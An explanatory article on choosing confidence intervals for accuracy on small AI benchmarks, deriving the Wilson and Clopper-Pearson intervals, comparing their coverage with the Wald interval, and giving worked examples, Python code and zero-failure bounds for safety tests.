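# Wilson and Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals for accuracy on small AI benchmarks

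## Why does the usual error bar fail on a small benchmark?

A language model that answers 18 of a benchmark's 20 questions correctly scores 90%. This score is only a rough estimate of how often the model gets such questions right, because models with quite different underlying success rates could easily have produced the same result. A confidence interval, which charts show as an error bar, expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 18 out of 20, a sensible 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

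Edwin B. Wilson published the Wilson score interval in 1927, and C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the Clopper-Pearson interval in 1934. AI researchers who report error bars mostly use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution (the bell curve). On a benchmark of 20 questions, that formula can give a range that extends above 100% or has zero width, and its 95% ranges can miss the true accuracy far more than 5% of the time.

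### Observed accuracy, true accuracy and coverage

Call each question or task in a benchmark an item, scored right or wrong. The observed accuracy, written p̂, is the share of items that the model got right: k out of n. The true accuracy, p, is the unknown probability of a correct answer, which p̂ estimates. The usual way to connect the two is to treat the n items as independent, each with the same chance p of success. The number of correct answers then follows the binomial distribution:

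P(k correct) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items are answered correctly. Real benchmarks don't fully meet these assumptions, since questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, but the usual error bar fails even when the assumptions hold.

With only 20 items, luck affects the score so much that a model with a true accuracy of 80% and one with a true accuracy of 95% could both plausibly score 18. The first will get 18 or more right 21% of the time, and the second will get 18 or fewer right 26% of the time.

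A confidence interval method takes k and n and returns a lower and an upper limit. If someone repeated the test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain p. That intended share is the nominal level. The coverage is the share that actually contain p, and a good method keeps it close to the nominal level.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, which should produce intervals that contain p in 95% of repetitions. This framework treats p as fixed, so a single interval, such as 70% to 97%, either contains it or doesn't. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that people commonly misread such an interval as having a 95% probability of containing p. A 95% Bayesian credible interval does contain p with 95% probability, given a starting assumption about which values of p are plausible.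 Neither kind of interval accounts for wrong answer keys or for test questions that leaked into a model's training data.

### How small current benchmarks are

Older test sets such as MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic) have a thousand questions or more, but many models already score close to the maximum on them. The tests that still separate strong models need expensive expert work on every item. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract.

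FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a more current case. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the full set has contained 338 problems since an update on June 12, 2026, and only 43 of them belong to Tier 4, the most difficult group. Two of the 43 are public, and evaluations normally use the other 41. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the model without an error bar. That score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and one more or one fewer would change it by 2.4 points.

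Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on work in a computer terminal, is hardly larger. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill et al., 2026) describes 89 tasks in version 2.0, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists 66 for version 4.0, from August 2026. The maintainers had removed eight, two of them because the latest models solved them on every attempt. Removing tasks in this way keeps a benchmark useful, but it also reduces n unless new tasks are added.

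Running the items costs money too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems with a default budget of $300 each, so one pass by one system could cost up to $20,400.

Even a large benchmark yields small samples when evaluators report results for subsets of it. The version of FrontierMath that Bowyer and colleagues described had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Epoch AI also separates the problems that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, can access from those it can't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems open to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Epoch AI found that this 30-point gap was not statistically significant.

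### The usual formula and its weak step

The usual error bar starts from the central limit theorem (CLT). Score each item 1 if right and 0 if wrong. One such score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent scores has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The theorem states that for large n this average follows a normal distribution closely. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so about 95% of the time

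|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This is not yet a usable interval, because the unknown p also appears under the square root. The usual formula gets round the problem by putting the observed p̂ there instead:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

Statisticians call this the Wald interval because it corresponds to a large-sample test by Abraham Wald. Some AI papers call it "CLT-based". The error from substituting p̂ for p disappears as n grows, because p̂ converges to p. At n = 20, p̂ is still noisy, and the formula uses it both to center the interval and to set its width.

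For 18 out of 20, the quantity under the root is 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045. Its square root is 0.067, and 1.96 times that is 0.131. The interval is therefore 76.9% to 103.1%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values but leaves the lower limit at 76.9%, well above the 70% that a better method gives. On a 20-item test, scores of 17, 18 and 19 all push the upper limit past 100%. The Tier 4 score of 40 out of 41 does the same, with a Wald interval of 92.8% to 102.3%.

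The usual error bar has zero width when a model gets every question right. At 20 out of 20, p̂(1 − p̂) is 1 × 0 = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken at face value, this means that twenty correct answers prove the model never makes a mistake. A score of 3 out of 3 gives the same interval, and a score of zero gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

Both problems turn up in real data. Bowyer and colleagues computed Wald intervals for language models on a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain and on the 15 problems of one 2025 exam in the AIME, a US mathematics competition. On each test, some error bars ran outside the range from 0 to 100% and others had zero width. Perfect and zero scores are not rare. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) measured how often certain protective behaviors appeared in 30 responses from each chatbot under each condition, and used Wilson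 intervals because many of the results were 0 out of 30 or 30 out of 30. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals for rates close to zero in small sets of tasks, and cites the Wald interval's low coverage as another reason to avoid it.

### Counting how often the interval misses

Low coverage is harder to spot than an impossible upper limit, because no single result gives it away. For a small benchmark, though, anyone can work it out exactly. Fix a value of p, list every possible score, compute the Wald interval for each, and add up the probabilities of the scores whose interval contains p. No simulation is necessary. For a model with a true accuracy of 95% on a 20-item test, the list is short:

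| Correct out of 20 | Probability of this score | Wald 95% interval | Contains 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | 100% to 100% | No |
| 19 | 37.7% | 85.4% to 104.6% | Yes |
| 18 | 18.9% | 76.9% to 103.1% | Yes |
| 17 | 6.0% | 69.4% to 100.6% | Yes |
| 16 | 1.3% | 62.5% to 97.5% | Yes |
| 15 or fewer | 0.3% | upper limit 94.0% or lower | No |

The four rows marked "Yes" add up to 63.9%, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true accuracy more than a third of the time. Nearly all the misses come from perfect scores.

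Substituting p̂ for p causes most of this failure. Suppose the model gets 20 out of 20. If its true accuracy p is 0.95, the standard deviation of the observed accuracy is √(0.95 × 0.05/20), or 4.9 points. A perfect score is only 5 points above 95%, about one standard deviation, so the normal approximation gives no reason to rule out 95%. The Wald interval excludes it only because it calculates the standard deviation from p̂ = 1, which gives zero instead of 4.9 points. Wilson's method keeps p in the variance, so scores of 18, 19 and 20 would all count as compatible with 95%, and coverage at p = 0.95 would be 92.5%.

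When true accuracy is high, a lucky run of answers pushes p̂ towards 100% and shrinks the estimated variance, so the usual interval is narrowest when p̂ most overestimates the true accuracy.

### Why no minimum number of items fixes it

The same enumeration shows that the 95% Wald interval can have poor coverage even at n = 30, roughly the size above which statistics courses often teach that the normal approximation is safe. Its coverage is 95.7% if the true accuracy is 50%, and 94.6% if it is 80%. Coverage falls to about 78% at a true accuracy of 95%, and to about 26% at 99%, because a model that good gets all 30 items right roughly three times in four.

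Perfect scores alone keep coverage below 95% as long as their probability is above 5%. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, a benchmark needs 59 items to bring that probability below 5%. For a model at 99%, it needs 299, and of the current benchmarks above, only the full FrontierMath set has that many. For any fixed n, coverage falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Coverage also jumps up and down as items are added, rather than rising steadily. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows this across a wide range of cases. At p = 0.5, where the normal approximation should be most accurate, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items, 90.4% with 18, and still only 91.9% with 40. The jumps occur because scores are whole numbers. With 17 items, the interval around a score of 5 just reaches 50%. With 18 items it falls just short, so the entire probability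 of scoring 5 stops counting toward coverage.

A tiny change in p can also shift coverage by several points. With 100 items, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 95.2% at p = 0.106 and 91.1% at p = 0.107. The formula treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, so the same figures hold for true accuracies of 89.4% and 89.3%. Their most extreme example has p = 0.005, equivalent to a model with a true accuracy of 99.5%. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592, because the interval from a test with exactly one error no longer reaches down to 99.5%.

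Textbooks offer more careful rules than "n above 30". Brown and colleagues collected the conditions in 11 popular texts. A common one requires both np and n(1 − p), the expected numbers of right and wrong answers, to be at least 5, or in stricter versions at least 10. An evaluator cannot check this, since p is what the test is supposed to estimate. Meeting the condition also doesn't ensure accurate coverage. With 40 items and p = 0.5, the expected counts are 20 right and 20 wrong, but coverage is the 91.9% already mentioned. Even as n grows without limit, the worst-case coverage under the rule is no better than 87.5% with a threshold of 5, and 92.6% with a threshold of 10.

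Other texts use p̂ instead of p, which makes the condition checkable. Brown and colleagues reject this version too, because coverage is an average over every score the test could have produced, including those that would have failed the check. Raising the nominal level doesn't fix the problem either. With 20 items, the coverage of the 99% Wald interval averages 88.3% across all values of p and never reaches 99%.

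Bowyer and colleagues also avoid setting a fixed number of datapoints above which the CLT becomes reliable. Their title warns against using it with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", and they kept that wording vague on purpose. Some of the jumps in coverage are unavoidable, since any method that turns a whole-number score into an interval will have them. The collapse near 0 and 100% comes from the plugged-in variance, and a different formula can avoid it.

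## How are the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated?

Both methods check each possible value of p, the model's true accuracy, and the interval consists of the values that could plausibly have produced the observed score. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 60% gets 18 or more items right out of 20 only 0.4% of the time, so a score of 18 is strong evidence against 60%, and the interval excludes it. A model with a true accuracy of 80% scores that high 21% of the time, so the interval includes 80%.

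Statisticians call this inverting a test, because it starts from the observed score and finds which values of p would make that score surprising, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from one value of p and finds which scores would be surprising. The interval leaves out the true p only when the test wrongly rejects it, so if that happens in 5% of repetitions, the interval has 95% coverage.

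*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) explains that the Wald interval is also an inverted test. The Wald test uses a single standard deviation, estimated from p̂, for every candidate accuracy, while Wilson's test recalculates the standard deviation for each candidate. Clopper and Pearson's test adds up binomial probabilities instead of using the normal approximation.

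### What the 1927 and 1934 papers set out to do

Edwin Wilson was professor of vital statistics at the Harvard School of Public Health when he published *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. At the time, researchers would report an estimate with its standard error and say that the true value probably lay within that range. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilson, Edwin Bidwell* (2008), Wilson objected that a true value is fixed and so cannot have a probable location. The estimate varies from one sample to the next.

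Wilson therefore considered possible values of the true proportion, p, and asked how unusual the observed proportion would be under each. McGill University's course notes *the 'proportion' parameter (π)* (2022) give a modern version of the argument. The lower limit is the value of p at which the observed proportion would be an unusually large overestimate, at the 97.5th percentile of possible results. The upper limit is the value at which it would be an unusually large underestimate, at the 2.5th percentile. The spread of possible results differs between the two limits, so the observed proportion need not lie halfway between them.

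In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) wanted limits that would contain the true proportion in a specified percentage of repeated samples. They argued that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability, which researchers had traditionally given as a plus-or-minus figure. Exact binomial limits were laborious to compute in 1934, so the paper included charts for finding the limits or planning a sample size.

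The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the term "confidence interval" in English in the same year, 1934, according to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026). Neyman later credited Wilson with the idea, but Wilson declined the credit, as *Maximum Fidelity* (2013) recounts.

### Deriving the Wilson interval

Wilson's method starts from the same inequality as the usual error bar. Under the normal approximation, the test keeps a candidate p if the observed accuracy lies within z standard deviations of it:

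|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Wilson kept the p under the root and solved for it, avoiding the Wald substitution of p̂, which *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) calls a "potentially big mistake". Squaring both sides removes the root:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying by n and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

The left side is a U-shaped curve in p, so it is zero or negative only between its two roots. Those roots are the limits of the interval, and the quadratic formula gives them:

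p = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For work by hand it is easier to multiply top and bottom by n and use the number of correct answers, k:

p = [k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

With 18 correct out of 20 and z = 1.96, z² is 3.84. The calculation then runs:

- The denominator is 20 + 3.84 = 23.84.
- The middle of the interval is (18 + 1.92)/23.84 = 83.6%.
- The root is √(1.8 + 0.96) = 1.661, so the half-width is 1.96 × 1.661/23.84 = 13.7 points.

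The interval is 69.9% to 97.2%. Substituting the limits into the original inequality confirms this. At p = 69.9%, the standard deviation of the observed accuracy is 10.3 points, and 1.96 times that is 20.1 points, the distance from 69.9% to 90%. At p = 97.2%, the standard deviation is 3.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 7.2 points, the distance from 97.2% to 90%. The interval extends almost three times as far below the observed accuracy as above it.

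This lopsidedness explains why the middle of the interval is 83.6% and not 90%. Results vary most when p is near ½, so a candidate on that side of p̂ can be further away and still be compatible with the score. Agresti and Coull write the midpoint as a weighted average of p̂ and ½:

midpoint = p̂ × n/(n + z²) + ½ × z²/(n + z²)

At n = 20, the weights are 84% on the observed accuracy and 16% on ½. At n = 300, the weight on ½ falls to about 1%, and an observed accuracy of 90% gives a midpoint of 89.5%. Adding 1.92 right answers and 1.92 wrong ones to the data would give the same midpoint. The Agresti-Coull interval rounds both numbers to 2.

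The limits can't go below 0 or above 1. At p = 1 the standard deviation is zero, because a model that is always right always scores 100%. Any lower score rules out p = 1, so the upper limit must be below 1. The same argument applies at p = 0. The quadratic is at or below zero when p = p̂ and at or above zero when p is 0 or 1, so one root lies between 0 and p̂ and the other between p̂ and 1.

For a perfect score, p̂ = 1 and the squared inequality simplifies to (1 − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. One root is p = 1, the upper limit. Dividing by 1 − p and solving gives the lower limit, n/(n + z²). For 20 out of 20, the Wilson lower limit is 20/23.84, or 83.9%, while the Wald interval has zero width.

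The "score" in "Wilson score interval" is the slope of the log-likelihood, not a benchmark score. It measures how quickly the data become more or less probable as p changes. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives the interval from this slope. At a candidate p, the slope is (k − np)/(p(1 − p)), and its standard deviation is √(n/(p(1 − p))). Dividing the slope by its standard deviation gives (k − np)/√(np(1 − p)). This is the distance between p̂ and p in standard deviations, so the score test is the same as the test above.

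### Deriving the Clopper-Pearson interval

Wilson's test still treats the number of correct answers as normally distributed. Clopper and Pearson's method uses the binomial distribution itself. Let X be the number of correct answers a model would get on a fresh run of n items, and let α be the error rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The method divides α equally between two one-sided tests:

- The lower limit is the p that solves P(X ≥ k | p) = α/2. For any smaller p, a score as high as k would be too unlikely.
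- The upper limit is the p that solves P(X ≤ k | p) = α/2. For any larger p, a score as low as k would be too unlikely.

Each equation has a single solution when k is between 1 and n − 1, because the chance of a high score rises steadily with p and the chance of a low score falls.

For 18 out of 20, the upper limit requires a true accuracy at which 18 or fewer correct answers have a probability of 2.5%. It is easiest to subtract the two higher scores from 1:

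P(X ≤ 18 | p) = 1 − 20p¹⁹(1 − p) − p²⁰

This can be solved by trial and error. The probability is 6.0% at p = 98% and 1.7% at p = 99%. It reaches 2.5% at p = 98.8%.

The lower limit comes from adding the probabilities of 18, 19 and 20 correct answers:

P(X ≥ 18 | p) = 190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰

This probability is 1.2% at p = 65% and 3.5% at p = 70%, and it reaches 2.5% at p = 68.3%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore 68.3% to 98.8%. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an interval of 1.2% to 31.7% for the reverse case, 2 successes in 20. Subtracting those limits from 100% gives the same 68.3% to 98.8%.

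Software avoids the trial and error by using the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. To see the connection, imagine drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each item and marking the item right if its number is at most p. The model then gets at least k items right exactly when the k-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, so P(X ≥ k | p) is the probability that a Beta(k, n − k + 1) variable is at most p. The two limits are therefore quantiles:

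- lower limit = the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)
- upper limit = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

For 18 out of 20, these are the 2.5% quantile of Beta(18, 3) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(19, 2).

When k = n, even a true accuracy of 100% is consistent with the data, so the upper limit is 1. The lower limit is the solution of pⁿ = α/2, which is p = (α/2)^(1/n). For 20 correct answers out of 20 at 95% confidence, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/20), or 83.2%. When k = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

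The table gives both intervals for these two scores and for 40 out of 41, which matches GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

| Correct answers | Wilson 95% interval | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 40 of 41 | 87.4% to 99.6% | 87.1% to 99.9% |

For 18 out of 20, each Clopper-Pearson limit lies about 1.6 points further out than the Wilson limit. A model with a true accuracy of 97.2%, Wilson's upper limit, has a 10.6% chance of getting 18 or fewer items right, but the normal approximation puts that chance at 2.5%. The approximation is poor here because the true distribution is skewed, with a long tail of low scores, and because the possible scores are five points apart.

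### What "exact" means

Textbooks and software often call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact". As Brown and colleagues note, the name refers to its derivation from the binomial distribution. If the binomial model holds, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95%, but not exactly 95%.

The guarantee follows from the two tests. The interval lies entirely below the true p only when the chance of a score that low or lower is under 2.5%. Together, all such scores have a probability under 2.5%. The same is true of scores that are too high, so the interval misses p at most 5% of the time.

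The interval usually misses less often than that because scores are whole numbers. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 16 or lower on a 20-item benchmark 1.6% of the time, and 17 or lower 7.5% of the time. No cutoff gives exactly 2.5%, so the test rejects 95% only for scores of 16 or lower. Even a perfect score has a probability of 36%, so the test never rejects 95% for being too low. The interval therefore misses 1.6% of the time, and its coverage is 98.4%.

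*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) says that some regulators require exact intervals because of their coverage guarantee. It also says that an exact method is a natural choice because the binomial distribution is often an accurate description of the data, not just an approximation.

### Safety tests with no observed failures

Safety evaluations often look for rare failures and find none. Suppose a tester gives a model 300 prompts designed to elicit dangerous instructions, and the model refuses every time. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the tester mainly wants to know how high it could be. The tester can calculate this with a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% error rate into one test.

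A model with failure rate q gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the q at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation. After n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 trials. The rule comes from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is roughly −q, so q is roughly 3/n.

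The rule works reasonably well even for small tests. For the 0-out-of-30 results in *Not the Same Protector*, it gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%. Thirty responses without the behavior are therefore compatible with a true rate of almost one in ten.

Bringing the exact upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. In 300 trials, a single failure raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. These figures assume independent trials, so a tester would learn much less from 300 rewordings of one prompt than from 300 separate prompts.

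A two-sided 95% interval gives a higher upper limit for the same data because it allows only 2.5% for each tail. Since ln(0.025) is −3.69, Agresti and Coull approximate the Clopper-Pearson upper limit after zero failures as 3.69/n, which is 1.2% for 300 trials. The Clopper-Pearson function in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, keeps α/2 in the remaining tail when the count is 0 or n, according to its documentation. A tester who wants the rule-of-three bound must therefore ask for a one-sided bound or set the confidence level to 90%. Lu explains that a one-sided 95% bound is the same as one limit of a two-sided 90% interval.

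An evaluator can also use a one-sided bound to show that accuracy is high enough. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 71.7%, while the lower limit of the two-sided interval is 68.3%. For 20 out of 20, the figures are 86.1% and 83.2%. The evaluator should decide on a one-sided bound before seeing the results, because picking whichever side looks more useful afterward will give a wrong bound more than 5% of the time.

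### Calculating both intervals in Python

The Python library SciPy computes both intervals from the two counts:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

result = binomtest(k=18, n=20)
wilson = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
exact = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")

print(wilson.low, wilson.high)   # about 0.699 and 0.972
print(exact.low, exact.high)     # about 0.683 and 0.988
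```

The documentation for SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* lists "exact", meaning Clopper-Pearson, as the default, so anyone who wants the Wilson interval has to request it. A third option, "wilsoncc", adds a continuity correction to Wilson's method, which changes the limits. Naming the arguments, as above, is safest. The code printed in Bowyer and colleagues passes the method before the confidence level, but SciPy expects the opposite order. For the rule-of-three example, the exact method with k=0, n=300 and confidence_level=0.90 gives an upper limit of 0.0099, which is the only limit to use.

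## Which interval performs better, and on what evidence?

For a model with a true accuracy of 95% on a 20-item benchmark, the Wilson interval contains the true accuracy in 92.5% of tests, the Clopper-Pearson interval in 98.4%, and the Wald interval in only 63.9%. The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson depends partly on whether a 95% interval should have coverage of about 95% or at least 95%, and statisticians disagree about this.

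### Why coverage changes with the true accuracy

The gap between the Wilson interval's 92.5% coverage and the Clopper-Pearson interval's 98.4% comes from a single score, 17 out of 20. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets that score in 6.0% of tests. The Wilson interval for 17 out of 20 ends at 94.8% and misses the true value, while the Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 96.8% and contains it. For every other score, the two intervals either both contain 95% or both miss it.

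As with the Wald interval, coverage jumps as p changes. A 20-item test has only 21 possible scores, so each method can produce only 21 intervals, and coverage jumps whenever p passes the end of one of them:

| True accuracy | Wilson coverage | Clopper-Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| 90% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 94.7% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 94.8% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
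| 95% | 92.5% | 98.4% |
| 99.2% | 85.2% | 98.9% |

As the true accuracy rises from 94.7% to 94.8%, it passes the upper Wilson limit for 17 correct answers, and coverage drops by more than six points. Clopper-Pearson coverage jumps in the same way at other true accuracies, but it can never fall below 95%, so it is well above 95% at most of them. Wilson coverage fluctuates around 95%, and Brown and colleagues found that its average over all true accuracies is very close to the nominal level, even for small n.

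The last row of the table matters for benchmarks where models score close to 100%. On 20 items, the Wilson interval for 19 correct answers ends at 99.1%. If the true accuracy is 99.2%, only a perfect score gives an interval that contains it, so the interval covers the true accuracy only 85.2% of the time. Brown and colleagues show that this dip in coverage occurs at every n. As n grows, the lowest coverage settles at about 83.8%, and the dip moves closer to a true accuracy of 100%. With 300 items, it lies at about 99.94%. To correct it, they widen the interval when there are only one or two errors, using a Poisson approximation, which suits rare events better than the normal one. For 19 out of 20, this raises the upper limit from 99.1% to 99.7%.

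### The case against "exact" intervals

Agresti and Coull argued in 1998 that an approximate interval can be better than an "exact" one. They found that the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage tends to be too high and the Wald interval's too low, while the Wilson interval's coverage is close to the nominal level even in very small samples. Judged by closeness to the nominal level, a 95% interval that covers the true value 98% or 99% of the time is also inaccurate, and the extra coverage makes the estimate less precise.

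Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2001. They called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advised against it unless the user strictly requires coverage of at least 95%. They also said that nobody should use the Wald interval, and recommended three replacements, including Wilson's.

The second is the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which is symmetric about 50% and gives extra weight to accuracies near 0 and 100%. After k correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 18 out of 20, this gives 71.6% to 97.9%. For a perfect score, Brown and colleagues set the upper limit to 100%, so the interval for 20 out of 20 is 88.3% to 100%. They considered that lower limit too high, so they proposed a modified version that uses the Clopper-Pearson limit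 of 83.2%.

The third is the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the Wald formula. A score of 18 out of 20 becomes 20 out of 24, and the interval is 68.4% to 98.2%. The method is easy to remember and corrects most of the Wald interval's poor coverage, but its upper limit can still exceed 100%. For a score of 20 out of 20, the interval is 80.6% to 102.7%.

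For 40 items or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, because the two perform so similarly that the choice is a matter of preference. On samples of up to about 20, the Agresti-Coull interval is on average two to four points wider than the Jeffreys interval. Above 40 items, the three are nearly the same, and Brown and colleagues recommend Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest to present. This advantage matters little to an evaluator whose software computes all three. In their reply to critics, Brown and colleagues preferred Wilson's method wherever "the need for simplicity can be relaxed even a little".

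### Should 95% mean "about" or "at least"?

The journal published the paper by Brown and colleagues with comments from other statisticians, who all accepted the case against the Wald interval. Some objected to the proposed replacements, however. George Casella complained that the Wilson interval doesn't maintain its stated confidence: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta rejected the premise that coverage above the nominal level is as bad as coverage below it. They argued that if discrete scores make exactly 95% coverage impossible, most people would prefer a method with more than 95% coverage to one with less.

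Corcoran and Mehta also tried to measure how much wider an interval must be to guarantee its coverage. On samples of 25, they compared the average widths of the recommended intervals with those of two exact methods less conservative than Clopper-Pearson. The exact intervals were at most 2.5 percentage points wider than the Jeffreys interval, and for success rates above 90% they were narrower than the Wilson interval. The original authors replied that a difference of up to 8% or 10% in relative width was not negligible.

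These other exact methods also have drawbacks, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. One of them, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, can give a 90% interval that extends outside the 95% interval for the same data. Others sometimes return two separate ranges with a gap between them. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids both problems and is available in most statistical software, which helps explain why people still use it even though narrower exact intervals exist.

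In their reply to Casella, Corcoran and Mehta, Brown and colleagues also questioned the value of guaranteed coverage. They argued that most statistical models only approximate reality, so coverage calculated from them is approximate too. They granted that the binomial model holds very precisely in some settings. It doesn't hold that precisely for AI benchmarks with related items, so the Clopper-Pearson guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

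In the same discussion, Agresti and Coull described the Clopper-Pearson interval as too conservative and suggested the mid-P interval as a compromise. The mid-P interval counts only half the probability of the observed score in each of the two binomial tests, and the Jeffreys interval closely approximates it. They preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and the Agresti-Coull interval for elementary teaching.

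### Tests with simulated language-model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods in simulations meant to resemble language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, and for each one simulated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items each. They repeated the experiment five times. The Wald interval's coverage was well below the nominal level on small datasets, and even at 100 items its 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both performed well, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide.

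The design favors the Bayesian interval because its uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, matches the distribution used to generate the true accuracies. With this match, a 95% credible interval is guaranteed to have 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried other distributions, including one for models that are likely to do well. The Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the Wald interval with these distributions, and often did better. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so its result in the main experiment is more informative.

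The same paper describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as equivalent to this Bayesian interval "with the uniform prior removed", which is not literally correct. With a uniform prior, the updated distribution after k correct answers is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), as if the model had answered one extra item correctly and one incorrectly. Removing both imaginary answers leaves Beta(k, n − k), which neither Clopper-Pearson limit uses. The lower limit, from Beta(k, n − k + 1), keeps the imaginary wrong answer, and the upper limit, from Beta(k + 1, n − k), keeps the imaginary right one, which moves each limit outward. For 18 out of 20, the uniform prior gives 69.6% to 97.0%, close to the Wilson interval. Removing the prior gives a narrower interval, 74.0% to 98.7%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, 68.3% to 98.8%, is wider than either. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*,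 which Bowyer and colleagues cite for the claim, accurately describes the Bayesian and Clopper-Pearson formulas as algebraically very similar. The Jeffreys interval uses Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), whose parameters are midway between those of the two Clopper-Pearson distributions.

### A wider test in 2026

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison and introduces a software package for small AI evaluations. For single proportions, Arawjo simulated 12 pass rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size, and made recommendations for 10 to 100 items. Arawjo also ran a test on random subsets of real benchmark results, such as a model's answers on the science test GPQA, treating the score on the full set as the truth.

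The comparison included the bootstrap, a popular general-purpose method. It draws many new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of their averages as the interval.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width | Coverage on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points | 95.6% |
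| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 97.5% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 91.0% |

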